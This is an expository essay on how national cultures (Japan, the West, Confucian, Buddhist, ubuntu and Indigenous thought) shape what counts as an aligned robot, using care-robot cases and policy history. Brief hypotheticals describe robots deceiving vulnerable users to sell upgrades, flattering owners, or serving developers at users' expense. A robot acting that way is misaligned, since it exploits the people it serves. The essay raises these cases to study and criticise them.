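# How National Culture Shapes What Counts as an Aligned Robot

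## What an aligned robot is and where culture could enter

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems do what they ought to do. Most of the research concerns software, but the problem also applies to robots. A robot that lifts people out of bed, follows them from room to room and hands them their pills can go wrong in ways a chatbot cannot. Many writers on robotics say that countries disagree about what a robot ought to do, and they usually contrast Japan with "the West". This claim is hard to assess because it does not specify which part of a robot's conduct culture shapes, and because "culture" can mean anything from folk religion to health insurance.

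### Alignment for a machine with a body

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides alignment into a technical problem, how to encode values so that a machine reliably acts on them, and a normative one, which values to encode. He doubts that engineers can finish the technical work first and then load any values they like, so fitting a robot to a new country may be harder than changing its language setting. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as total happiness, better than it suits rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of the best total.

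Later methods have made loading values look simpler. Engineers can give a language model a written list of principles, a "constitution", and have the model criticise and revise its own answers against it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) extends the method to robots. Because a constitution is a text, a country's norms could be written into it. Getting the robot to physically do what the text requires is still the technical problem.

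An *alignment target* is the standard that a robot's behaviour should meet. Gabriel's candidates include the user's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, as well as moral values, and these can easily conflict. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot told to clean the kitchen. If it mixes bleach with ammonia, it follows the instruction but not the user's intention, possibly with fatal results.

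Sinha and colleagues define misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, even when the user means no harm. The test is whether those people think the robot *should* do something, not whether it could. A robot may plan badly, for instance by deciding to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. It may plan sensibly to pick up a bag of chips but then crush them. Or it may do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons, which makes its next failure hard to foresee.

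*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research, uses "embodied AI" only for machines that learn, act and respond to their surroundings in a continuous loop, while "robot" also covers preprogrammed and remote-controlled machines. Local cultural standards can reach a preprogrammed robot only through its designers, its buyers and the rules it has to satisfy, but a learning robot could also pick them up from its training data or the household it works in.

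*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that full alignment is impossible for robots that keep learning. Nobody can consult everyone about which values to install. A short list of values leaves too much to interpretation, a long one contains conflicts, values change over time, and engineers may fail to capture them. It recommends that designers work like playground builders, who cannot stop children from falling but can keep the drop low and the ground soft. The remaining risk should be limited, justified and open to reassessment. Someone has to judge which risks are acceptable, and countries might already disagree about that.

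### Four layers of the target

It helps to consider each part of the target separately, because a claim about culture can be true of one part and false of another.

The most basic layer is avoiding injury. For physical safety, roboticists define a set *F* of dangerous states of the robot and its surroundings, such as collisions or grips above the force limit, and design the controller so that the actual state *x*(*t*) stays outside *F* at every moment *t*. This method works poorly for what Sinha and colleagues call semantic safety, the common-sense knowledge that blueberries need cutting up before a baby eats them and that blankets do not belong on heaters, because nobody can list all such cases in advance. Culture matters less for this layer than for others, since infants choke on blueberries in every country. But societies may tolerate different amounts of risk, and a robot that never hurts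 anyone can still feel dangerous to people who cannot interpret its movements.

A robot must also behave properly in its role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than simply match its user's preferences, which shift, conflict and sometimes aim at harming others. They note that developers partly do this already, because when companies train a system on human ratings, they typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, and seldom what the raters would like for themselves. In their view, a good assistant admits its uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, puts deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and refuses to harm third parties. They leave the exact criteria for society to settle. Culture could clearly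 influence those criteria, since people in different places expect different things of a nurse, a guest or a grown-up child.

An aligned robot also needs a way to choose whom to serve first. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the machine-ethics researchers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe two residents of a care home who want the same television remote. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that she watched her favourite show yesterday. Being helpful does not settle such a case, because helping one resident means refusing the other. There are also parties outside the room. Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling count four parties in all (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) and examine the relation between each pair. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) builds on their scheme to consider systems that advance the developer's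 interests at the user's expense.

The remaining layer is the robot's status among people. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (Jecker and Nakazawa, 2022) contrasts a view it calls Western, of robots as instruments for human purposes, with one it calls Japanese, of robots as partners. Design shapes a robot's status, as well as people's attitudes, because designers choose whether it has a name and a face, whether it asks for affection, and whether it is marketed as a member of the family. A robot could be safe, well-mannered and fair to everyone in the house and still have a status that its owners think no machine should have.

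### What a national culture is, and how people measure one

A *national cultural framework* is the set of values, stories, habits and institutions that most people in a country supposedly share. Jecker and Nakazawa use "Japanese" and "Western" for traits that are common in those places, but they deny that everyone there has these traits or that only people there do.

Including institutions makes the definition of culture realistic but also imprecise. If a country's insurance rules are part of its culture, then culture explains every robot that insurers pay for, and the explanation is uninformative. To make a useful claim that culture shaped a robot, researchers have to identify the particular value, story or habit involved and compare it with rival explanations, such as the law, funding or the number of old people.

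The best-known attempt to put numbers on national culture comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who describes it in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*. In the 1970s he had more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of the computer company IBM in 40 countries. He first compared individuals and got nowhere for a long time. When he compared the average answers of whole countries instead, patterns appeared. The current model scores each country from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

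- power distance, which concerns how a society deals with inequality
- uncertainty avoidance, or stress in the face of an unknown future
- individualism as against collectivism
- masculinity as against femininity, his label for how a society divides emotional roles between men and women
- long-term as against short-term orientation
- indulgence as against restraint.

Surveying only IBM staff had the advantage that respondents resembled each other in much besides nationality, but they were hardly a cross-section of any country. Hofstede answers doubts about the scores by citing their correlations with outside data, more than 400 of them for the first five dimensions. Some of those correlations also make the scores harder to interpret. Individualism, for example, correlates with national wealth, so anyone who attributes a difference between two countries' robots to individualism has to rule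 out that the richer country just had more to spend.

The World Values Survey polls the general public. Together with its European sister project, it carried out 102 surveys between 2017 and 2022, with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places each country on two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The first axis mostly tracks the importance of religion. World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* (2020) groups Japan with South Korea and Taiwan in a cluster labelled "Confucian". Neither this map nor Hofstede's index measures attitudes to robots, so inferring a country's views on care robots from its position requires more argument and data.

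A country's position on the map is also a poor guide to any one person in it. According to KTH, the Swedish technical university, the map's two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in ten survey indicators. That figure doesn't measure how much people vary within each country. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people in two countries rate from 0 to 100 how firmly a care robot should keep its user's secrets. The averages are 60 and 50, and the answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If we draw one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the higher average gives the lower answer about 36 times in 100.

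Hofstede's dimensions have a deeper problem than overlap, which is that a person has no "true" score for the national figure to estimate. Hofstede built the dimensions from questions whose country averages correlate, and he warns that individuals' answers to the same questions usually do not correlate and may even correlate in the opposite direction. Sociologists call inferring an individual's traits from a group's the ecological fallacy. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of this style of research, extends the objection to groups below the national level, such as firms, sectors and generations, so a country's score is no better a guide to one nursing home or robot maker than to one person.

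Hofstede also holds that people acquire their basic values before the age of ten and that national differences in these values take generations to change. If opinion about robots in a country swings within five years, such values are a poor explanation for the change.

### Three questions to keep apart

1. Do people's standards for robots differ between countries? This is a factual question, and *descriptive contingency* is the claim that they do.
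2. Did such a difference cause a particular design or rule? This is a question about history.
3. Does the difference change what a robot ought to do? *Normative contingency* is the moral claim that it does.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Two populations could hold different views about robots, yet their manufacturers could build the same machine because they sell to the same hospitals under the same safety standard. Populations that agree about robots could also get different machines because their laws on medical data differ. Surveys can answer only the factual question. Answering the historical question requires design records, budgets, dates and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

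The moral question needs an argument as well as evidence. Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that what people do or believe cannot by itself settle what ought to be done, because people can be mistaken. A moral relativist would resist that step, but even someone who accepts it can allow local opinion to matter. For example, a robot following the same principle in two homes, "do what the patient agreed to beforehand", will act differently if the patients agreed to different things.

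### The missed-medicine case

A care robot helps older, ill or disabled people, or those who look after them. Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives at home with one. It reminds her to take her medicine and detects that she has skipped it. She asks it not to tell her daughter. What should the robot do?

Variants of this case have a long history in machine ethics. The Andersons programmed a small humanoid called Nao to balance three duties towards a patient: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A doctor enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur. Nao emails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot with three options: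 report to a care worker at once, log the missed dose and move on, or remind the resident again. Ramanayake and Nallur note that reminding the resident endlessly amounts to logging the missed dose. Their robot has adjustable settings for how much it favours autonomy, wellbeing and risk. It makes exceptions to its rules only when those settings and a store of expert opinion, all from one care practitioner, both allow it. A manufacturer could change the settings and replace the practitioner for every new market, but somebody would still have to decide which settings are right.

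The injury layer depends first on the medical effects of a missed dose. Skipping a vitamin pill is her own decision on almost any view, but skipping a dose of insulin may become an emergency by evening.

How the robot should respond to her request may also depend on its role. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, ran 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. They conclude that a robot that serves as an extension of the healthcare team may legitimately report a patient who does not follow treatment. If it serves as a companion, reporting could destroy the trust that made it worth having. The researchers were surprised that the older participants were the most willing to let the robot pass information to professionals, though some older participants called the idea "unethical" or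 "Big Brother-ish". One carer suggested that the nurse and patient read the robot's printout together, so that the robot would not be informing on the patient.

The daughter's stake in her mother's health raises the question of whom the robot should serve. If her mother falls ill, she may be the one who leaves work to care for her. Jenkins and Draper asked their groups about a similar case, in which a man would not let his robot alert his family when he fell. Some participants from every category thought the family's interests deserved weight. Others, discussing the man's gambling, suspected that relatives might be protecting their inheritance. A nurse has a different claim because, unlike the daughter, she belongs to the care team. The mother asked the robot not to tell her daughter, but her request did not cover anyone else, so the robot could honor it and still inform the nurse.

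The meaning of her request depends on the robot's status. If the robot is an appliance, she has asked for a privacy setting, and whoever configured it may have a say in that. If it is a companion, she has confided in it, and a message to her daughter would feel like betrayal even if the robot feels nothing. A designer who gave the robot a warm voice and made it regularly ask how she slept has encouraged her to confide in it, and is partly responsible for what happens to the information she shares.

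## Tool, companion or member of the community: the status of a robot

Whether the older woman's robot is an appliance or a confidant depends on its status, a word people use for at least three things. The people around a robot decide its social role, such as gadget, colleague or family member. Legislatures and courts decide its legal status. It may also have *moral standing*, which means its treatment matters morally for its own sake, and not only because somebody owns it or loves it. Having one kind of status doesn't guarantee having the others. A company is a legal person although nobody thinks it can feel pain. Most courts treat dogs, which can feel pain, as property. A teddy bear can be one of the family without having rights or feelings. Writers who contrast Japan with the West often treat evidence about one kind of status as evidence about another.

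### Robots as products

The clearest statement of the tool view is a set of five rules from Britain. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group's rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics*.

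The group started by rejecting the three laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order. No robot could know every way in which a person might come to harm. More importantly, Asimov addressed his laws to robots, and the group thought that only the people who design, sell and use robots can be the subjects of a law. Its own rules are for those people:

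1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security. A determined owner can turn almost any tool into a weapon, so the rule covers only what a robot is designed for. The group accepted that this would cost manufacturers some business, but thought civilians would not accept robots as safe without it.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law. The group's example is a care robot that monitors a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. Its designers have to weigh the medical benefit against her privacy and her right to refuse treatment.
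3. Robots are products and should be as safe and secure as other products. Consumer standards already give people reason to trust toys and household appliances, and robots need similar tests, plus protection from hackers. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves against thieves and vandals.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Once an owner has become attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge her for meeting them.
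5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain registers the keepers of cars but not the owners of cats and dogs. The group preferred the car model, because anyone a robot injures may want compensation.

The rule on deception is milder than the word "tool" suggests. Boden and colleagues found it the hardest rule to phrase. They welcome robots that give comfort and some companionship to people who cannot keep pets. They also allow a robot to seem truly intelligent, as long as anyone dealing with it can find out what it is. The rule would probably allow a robot that behaved like a puppy, but it would forbid one that whined until its owner bought an upgrade.

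These principles are voluntary, although a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporated them in 2016. They make a good case for holding humans responsible for what robots do, but they do not show that robots lack moral standing. A newborn baby has moral standing without being responsible for anything. Boden and colleagues assert that robots are not people without arguing for it, and for the robots of 2010 the claim hardly needed an argument. If a later robot could suffer, people could make its manufacturer pay for the damage it did and also object to anyone hurting it.

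### Electronic personality in Europe

The idea of giving robots a legal status of their own entered European politics through the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Members of the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the harder it is to regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. They were worried about compensation, because if a robot learns from experience and then injures someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, the victim may be unable to prove that any human was at fault.

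Parliament listed six possible remedies for the Commission to study. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The proposal did not require anyone to believe that robots had feelings, since companies are also legal persons, which is why they can hold money and pay damages. In the same resolution, Parliament kept to the view of robots as tools, holding that responsibility must for now lie with a human and that humans should control intelligent machines at all times. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, the member who led the work, meant to start a debate about liability and did not claim that electronic personality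 was the best solution.

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April. The number had reached 257 by early June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), in which one of the signatories explains the decision to sign.

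The signatories thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted Parliament's picture of robots. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Robots with the same legal status as humans might acquire rights that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. If robots were instead treated like companies, people would have to represent and direct them, according to the passage quoted in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*.

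The human-rights objection only partly applies, because Parliament had proposed making robots liable for debts and had not mentioned rights. The signatory on the RENFORCE Blog replies that responsibility normally brings some rights, but a limited company has both duties and rights, and nobody mistakes it for a human being. The comparison with companies raises a stronger objection to the proposal. A robot has no income unless somebody gives it one, so humans would have to fund its debts, and insurance or a compensation fund could do that without creating a new kind of legal person. The signatory also finds Parliament's definition of autonomy, the ability to take and carry out decisions without outside control, hard to apply to a machine that somebody built.

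Some Western scholars took a position in between. Bendert Zevenbergen (2018) and his co-authors proposed five necessary conditions for AI personhood (technological, economic, legal, moral and social). They judged that AI did not meet them and was unlikely to soon. That leaves personhood possible in principle, which the letter seemed to rule out.

Parliament itself dropped the idea of electronic personality. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems do not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The draft regulation attached to the resolution describes serving humanity as the systems' "sole task". Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It wanted whoever operates a system to be liable, much as a car's owner is, which is close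 to what the British group had suggested ten years earlier. Both resolutions were requests to the Commission, not laws. Electronic personality never became law, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI systems.

### Partners, relatives and customers in Japan

The companion view has no single text as clear as the British principles. People who attribute it to Japan usually point to declarations, ceremonies and habits, whose legal effects are easy to overestimate.

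In February 2004, participants in an international robot fair in Fukuoka issued the World Robot Declaration. They expected next-generation robots to be partners that coexist with people, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also promised to create a market for these robots through special test zones, standards and purchases by public bodies. The declaration gave robots no rights and put no binding duties on anyone. The word "partner" at least partly described how the industry hoped customers would see its products.

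The city of Nanto went further, at least formally. At the start of the 2010s it gave Paro, a furry robot seal used in dementia care, a *koseki*, the family register in which Japan records its citizens' births, marriages and deaths. The entry names Paro's Japanese developer as its father. In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), the philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021) describes how his American colleague David Gunkel used the case against the British principles. Gunkel argues that the idea of robots as mere tools seems right from a Western point of view, and that presenting it as universal is ethnocentric.

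Paro's registration is weak evidence for that, because it was symbolic and did not make Paro a legal person. Paro cannot own property, inherit or sue, and if it injures a patient, any claim will be against a person or a company. The registration shows that a Japanese city found it appropriate, or good publicity, to honour a robot as a relative. The Buddhist memorial services that owners have held for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, also express attachment without changing the robot's legal status.

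The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whose work Kureha discusses, takes a more critical view of Paro. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have a family register of their own unless they become citizens, yet Paro, a robot with a Japanese "father", received one. In her reading, Japan gives special treatment to whoever belongs to the Japanese nation, human or robot, while Western countries give it to humans as such. If she is right, treating robots as members of the community is weak evidence that the community is generous.

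*Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a master's thesis based on fieldwork in 2025, describes a more recent movement among robot owners, the Robot Friendly project. Tomomi Ota, who has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014, founded it in 2020. Owners wanted to take their robots to cafés and shops but often stayed at home because they did not know whether they would be welcome. Shopkeepers who accept robots can now put up a blue sticker showing a girl with a shopping bag and a small robot above the words "You can enter with your robot". More than sixty ambassadors, who live with robots themselves, recruit new places.

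At the Osaka Expo in September 2025, the project also presented three "promises" as its own answer to Asimov's laws of robotics: people and robots respect each other's existence, act together as members of society, and learn and grow together. The promises do not include obedience, which Asimov's laws require. Ota and her co-author Rikiya Yamamoto derived them from 104 everyday scenes, such as a robot entering a café or riding a train. For each scene, they worked out what the robot, the person living with it, other people involved, the facility and third parties should each attend to. This makes the promises more practical than they sound, though Gray acknowledges that today's robots cannot take part in society as the promises describe.

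Legally, the sticker is a shopkeeper's invitation. It gives nobody a right to take a robot into other shops, whereas Japanese law requires places open to the public to admit disabled people's assistance dogs. In a separate effort with a similar name to the project's, Japan's industry ministry has since 2019 funded "robot-friendly" surroundings in facility management, food, retail and logistics. An industry association also publishes standards that let robots use lifts and pass through security doors. These changes may do more than any sticker to bring robots into public buildings, but they are for robots that clean floors and carry goods, so they fit the view of robots as tools.

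One of Gray's interviews suggests that the contrast between tool and companion is less stark. An older man in Tokyo told Gray that he could not imagine life without SAKURA, his LOVOT, a small robot designed to be cuddled. Asked whether SAKURA had a heart, he said that he felt one, but understood that a computer had created it. His love for the robot is consistent with the British rule on transparency, since he knows that it is a machine. He trusts SAKURA because it depends on him, but fears that capable humanoids might one day conquer people. Boden and colleagues would be more worried than he is about that dependence, because an unscrupulous manufacturer could exploit a robot's apparent neediness. Like most of the people Gray interviewed, he is an enthusiast, so their views are weak evidence of what other Japanese people think.

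### Whether international guidance is Western

Jecker and Nakazawa believe the difference between Japan and the West has distorted international guidance. They rely on a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, most of them from private companies and government agencies. Five values each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Six others were less common: doing good, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

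Jecker and Nakazawa regard the five common values as precautionary and link them to the West, where the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots set out to exterminate humanity. They link the other six to Japan, where the comic-book robot boy Mighty Atom has defended people since 1951. They also see Shinto as joining humans and machines instead of ranking them. They conclude that supposedly international guidance mostly expresses Western values, and they recommend combining the two lists. The combined list would temper Japan's enthusiasm with caution, and its optimism would help people everywhere see that some risks are worth taking.

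They are right that guidance that only lists harms is incomplete, whether or not the missing values are Japanese. But their case for where the values come from is weak, because they match the values to films, religions and government plans instead of checking whether Japanese guidelines in the sample differ from Western ones. Even the match is doubtful, since three of the supposedly Japanese values also appear in the European Parliament's 2017 code of conduct for robotics engineers, which lists doing good as its first principle, includes autonomy and demands respect for human dignity. A more ordinary explanation for the precaution is that companies and agencies write ethics guidelines largely to prevent harm and avoid blame, which they have as much reason to do in Japan as in Europe.

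Their reading of the West also has exceptions, several of which they report themselves. Western audiences love R2-D2 and WALL-E. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave medals and funerals to their bomb-disposal robots, and one soldier reportedly ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Their attachment looks much like that of AIBO's owners, though Shinto presumably had little influence on the soldiers.

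Japan's Mighty Atom obeys Asimov's laws, so he is a partner who takes orders. The government plans that Jecker and Nakazawa quote describe robots as family members, but justify them largely as a way to fill jobs and solve the problem of nursing care. Jecker and Nakazawa also use the seven "moonshot" research goals to illustrate Japanese values, but several of these, including those on quantum computers and the food supply, have little to do with robots. Kureha reviews comparative surveys and finds little support for the belief that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots.

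The main problem is that Jecker and Nakazawa combine two separate contrasts: optimism versus caution, and partner versus tool. Boden and colleagues are optimists who see robots as tools. Their first message to researchers is about robots' "immense positive impact", and they complain of fear-mongering. The man with the LOVOT sees his robot as a companion but is frightened of humanoids. Adding optimism to international guidance might lead to more robots, but it would not by itself give them a higher status.

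### Standing through relationships

Western philosophers have mostly tied a robot's moral standing to properties of the robot itself, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. A relational account starts from the robot's relationships with others. Gunkel and the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh have defended versions of this account in the West. Confucian role ethics also starts from relationships, though it bears more on how a robot should behave than on what people owe it.

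Ubuntu is an ethical tradition from southern Africa whose best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei apply it to Klara, the robot companion of a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. They argue that Klara has moral standing because of her relationships and her pro-social virtues. In much ubuntu thought, personhood is something one grows into by living well with others, so being manufactured need not disqualify a robot. By the same standard, even a very lifelike robot would have a weak claim to moral standing if it cut its owner off from her family or flattered her to sell her things.

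Klara is an easy case, however, because she narrates the novel and readers know that she has thoughts and hopes. Nobody knows that about a real robot. Thaddeus Metz, who also draws on African philosophy, bases moral standing on a being's capacity to take part in communal relationships, including as the one others help or harm. A robot with no welfare of its own would not qualify. Because a friendless person still has the capacity for friendship, Metz avoids the ugly consequence of relational accounts that such a person would matter less than a popular one. But a capacity belongs to the individual, so we again have to ask what is inside the robot.

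Buddhism denies that anyone has a permanent self or soul, so a Buddhist cannot deny robots moral standing just because they lack one. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020), the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts from the Buddhist concern with the suffering of sentient beings. On this view, a robot would gain moral standing if it became able to suffer. Until then, what matters is whether it adds to or relieves the suffering of others. Hongladarom is at least as interested in what a good robot would be like. He thinks a machine needs ethical as well as technical excellence, and his ideal for it is enlightenment, a far more ambitious alignment target than obedience.

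The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, whom Jecker and Nakazawa quote, is more generous. He reasons that if dogs, insects and bacteria have buddha-nature, roughly the potential for awakening, then robots must have it too. Mori thinks that recognising it in machines brings people into harmony with them. But buddha-nature does not determine how much consideration a robot deserves. If it gives robots moral standing, it gives the same standing to bacteria, which people wipe off surfaces without remorse.

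In the essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions, without claiming to speak for all Indigenous peoples. They reject the assumption that humans are the centre of creation and ask how AI could join a circle of kin that already includes animals, land and stones. Kin need not be intelligent in the usual sense, since stones are not. Kite, writing from Lakota thought, in which stones can have agency, points out that computers consist of materials from the earth as well as code. A machine would gain standing through relations of respect and mutual obligation, which would bind its makers and possibly the machine itself.

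Those obligations also extend to the land. If a robot's metals came from a ruined valley, its making would have begun with a wrong done to kin, which neither its gentle voice nor its owner's affection would put right. Neither the British principles nor the promises of Robot Friendly cover where a robot's materials come from. But the circle of kin leaves much undecided. Kinship does not rank relatives' claims, so even if stones and rivers are relatives too, someone still has to judge what a robot may ask of people when its claims conflict with theirs.

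## Harmony and social roles as standards of robot conduct

A robot's status as a relative, colleague or appliance does not settle how it should behave, since each of these can be good or bad. Writers who draw on Japanese and Chinese thought often propose that a robot should preserve harmony and do what its social role requires. Both ideas can serve as alignment targets, but only if harmony means more than the absence of open conflict.

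### Harmony without sameness

*Harmony* (Japanese *wa*, Chinese *he*) means good relations among people who differ, valued for their own sake. Members of a harmonious family may want quite different things, but they handle their differences in a way each can accept, and they prefer this to winning every argument.

The *Analects*, the sayings attributed to Confucius (551–479 BCE), contains the best-known formula for harmony, which says that exemplary people harmonise without being the same, while petty people are the same without harmonising. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, the ruler of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him, and his minister Yan Ying replies that the man merely agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which a cook combines fish with vinegar, salt and plums, and mere agreement to seasoning water with more water. A good minister,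 he explains, points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes and what is right with a plan he dislikes.

Harmony therefore differs from agreement, such as the courtier's, and from obedience. If a son orders a robot to lock his mother in her room, an obedient robot will do it and wreck relations in the house. Harmony also differs from politeness, which concerns how people speak to each other. Politeness usually helps, but a courteous robot could tell each member of a family what they want to hear until none of them trusts it, and a blunt warning can save a friendship.

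### Rinri and the space between people

Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006) connects harmony with the conduct of Japanese robots through the Japanese word for ethics. Nineteenth-century scholars had trouble translating the English word. In 1870 the philosopher Amane Nishi proposed a term that meant studying a person's place within relationships. An 1879 translation meant the study of morality, and in 1881 *rinri*, an older Confucian word, replaced these terms. *Rin* refers to an orderly body of people and *ri* to a reasonable way of doing things. Kitano reads *rinri* as the reasonable way to form order and keep human relations harmonious.

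Kitano also draws on Tetsuro Watsuji, whose study of ethics appeared in three volumes between 1937 and 1949. Watsuji starts from *ningen*, the Japanese word for a human being, which combines the characters for "person" and "between". He holds that people are both individuals and members of society, and that ethics is the study of what lies between people. Kitano extends this "betweenness" to a robot and its owner. In Kitano's account, the robot should respect its owner, act in harmony and behave ethically as long as the owner treats it properly, and only the owner can create such a relationship.

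This standard covers only two parties, so it offers little help when a robot's conduct affects a third. For example, a robot could be in perfect harmony with its owner while endangering the neighbours.

The etymology is also weak evidence about Japan. The Chinese and Korean words for ethics use the same two characters, so the word cannot explain what is special about Japanese robots. The English word "ethics" comes from a Greek word for character, and few people would use that to predict how a European robot behaves.

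Kitano provides some evidence against the idea that *rinri* shapes actual designs. Kitano worked on several government robot projects, including rescue robots, and reports hardly ever having had occasion to discuss ethics during development. This doesn't trouble Kitano, who argues that Japanese people already expect robots to be safe, useful and harmonious. An unspoken expectation could influence engineers, but to show that it did, someone would have to find a design choice that engineers without the expectation would have made differently. For now, *rinri* is Kitano's interpretation of the designs, and the engineers do not cite it.

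### From a role to its duties

Philosophers who work with Chinese sources have written more specific instructions. *Role ethics* is the view that duties come from one's roles and relationships, such as child, nurse or guest. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, derives seven principles for robots from virtues in the *Analects*:

1. A robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.
2. If it has other options, it should not do to people what they would least want.
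3. It must speak and act in a trustworthy way.
4. It must judge each situation flexibly and choose the most fitting action.
5. It must be humble in speech and manner.
6. It must respect its task and whoever it is talking to.
7. It must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this breaks the first two principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

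The first principle expresses the virtue of loyalty. Liu argues that Confucian loyalty is directed at one's role and the moral duties it carries, not at one's superior, so it can require disobedience. In support, Liu quotes a remark attributed to Confucius in the *Zuozhuan*, that guarding one's post is better than guarding the Way. The remark is about a gamekeeper whom the ruler of Qi summoned by waving a bow. The proper signal for a gamekeeper was a leather cap, so the man stayed where he was, disobeying the ruler out of loyalty to his post. The ruler had him arrested but let him go after hearing his explanation.

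Liu wants robots to have narrow roles because powerful machines with general discretion would be dangerous. A care robot should not decide whether a patient's life is worth living. A driverless car should protect the person inside it, even if swerving into a tree would save a busload of children. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, a robot driving the trolley should divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but a robot that happens to be passing should not intervene.

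Liu counts these verdicts in favour of the Confucian model, but they could equally count against it, since four lives depend on the robot's job description. The first principle also gives no way to criticise the job itself. If a company assigns a robot the role of selling vitamins to lonely people, loyalty requires the robot to sell them, and only the other principles could prevent it. The second might, because it relies on a ranking of what people most want to avoid. Liu thinks people may want to avoid radical injustice even more than physical harm, in which case a robot with a suitable role could conceivably join an uprising, a surprising result for a system that begins with keeping to one's role.

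### When a robot should object

*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a robot refuses to take part in a wrong, it should sometimes also blame the person who asked.

They begin with evidence that a robot influences people's morals whether or not anyone intends it to. In earlier experiments by two of them, participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy a computer. There were two computers in the room, so the robot asked which one the person meant. Afterwards participants were more inclined to think destroying it was permissible. By asking this, the robot implied that the order was acceptable.

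Early Confucians described five basic relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues think the role of a robot that lives with someone for years, such as a care robot, is most like that of a friend. Confucian friends are supposed to help each other become better people. A friend who sees you about to do wrong therefore has a duty to remonstrate, that is, to object openly and give reasons, and would fail as a friend by flattering you instead.

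The robot's role also affects when it should blame someone. Zhu and colleagues follow the seventeenth-century Confucian Wang Fuzhi, who held that a selfish desire recedes if blame comes at once. A robot should therefore speak up when it detects a bad intention in a request, since scolding people for what they have already done achieves less. It should also speak only if blame is likely to make the person reflect, which it can judge only with a model of what the person believes and feels.

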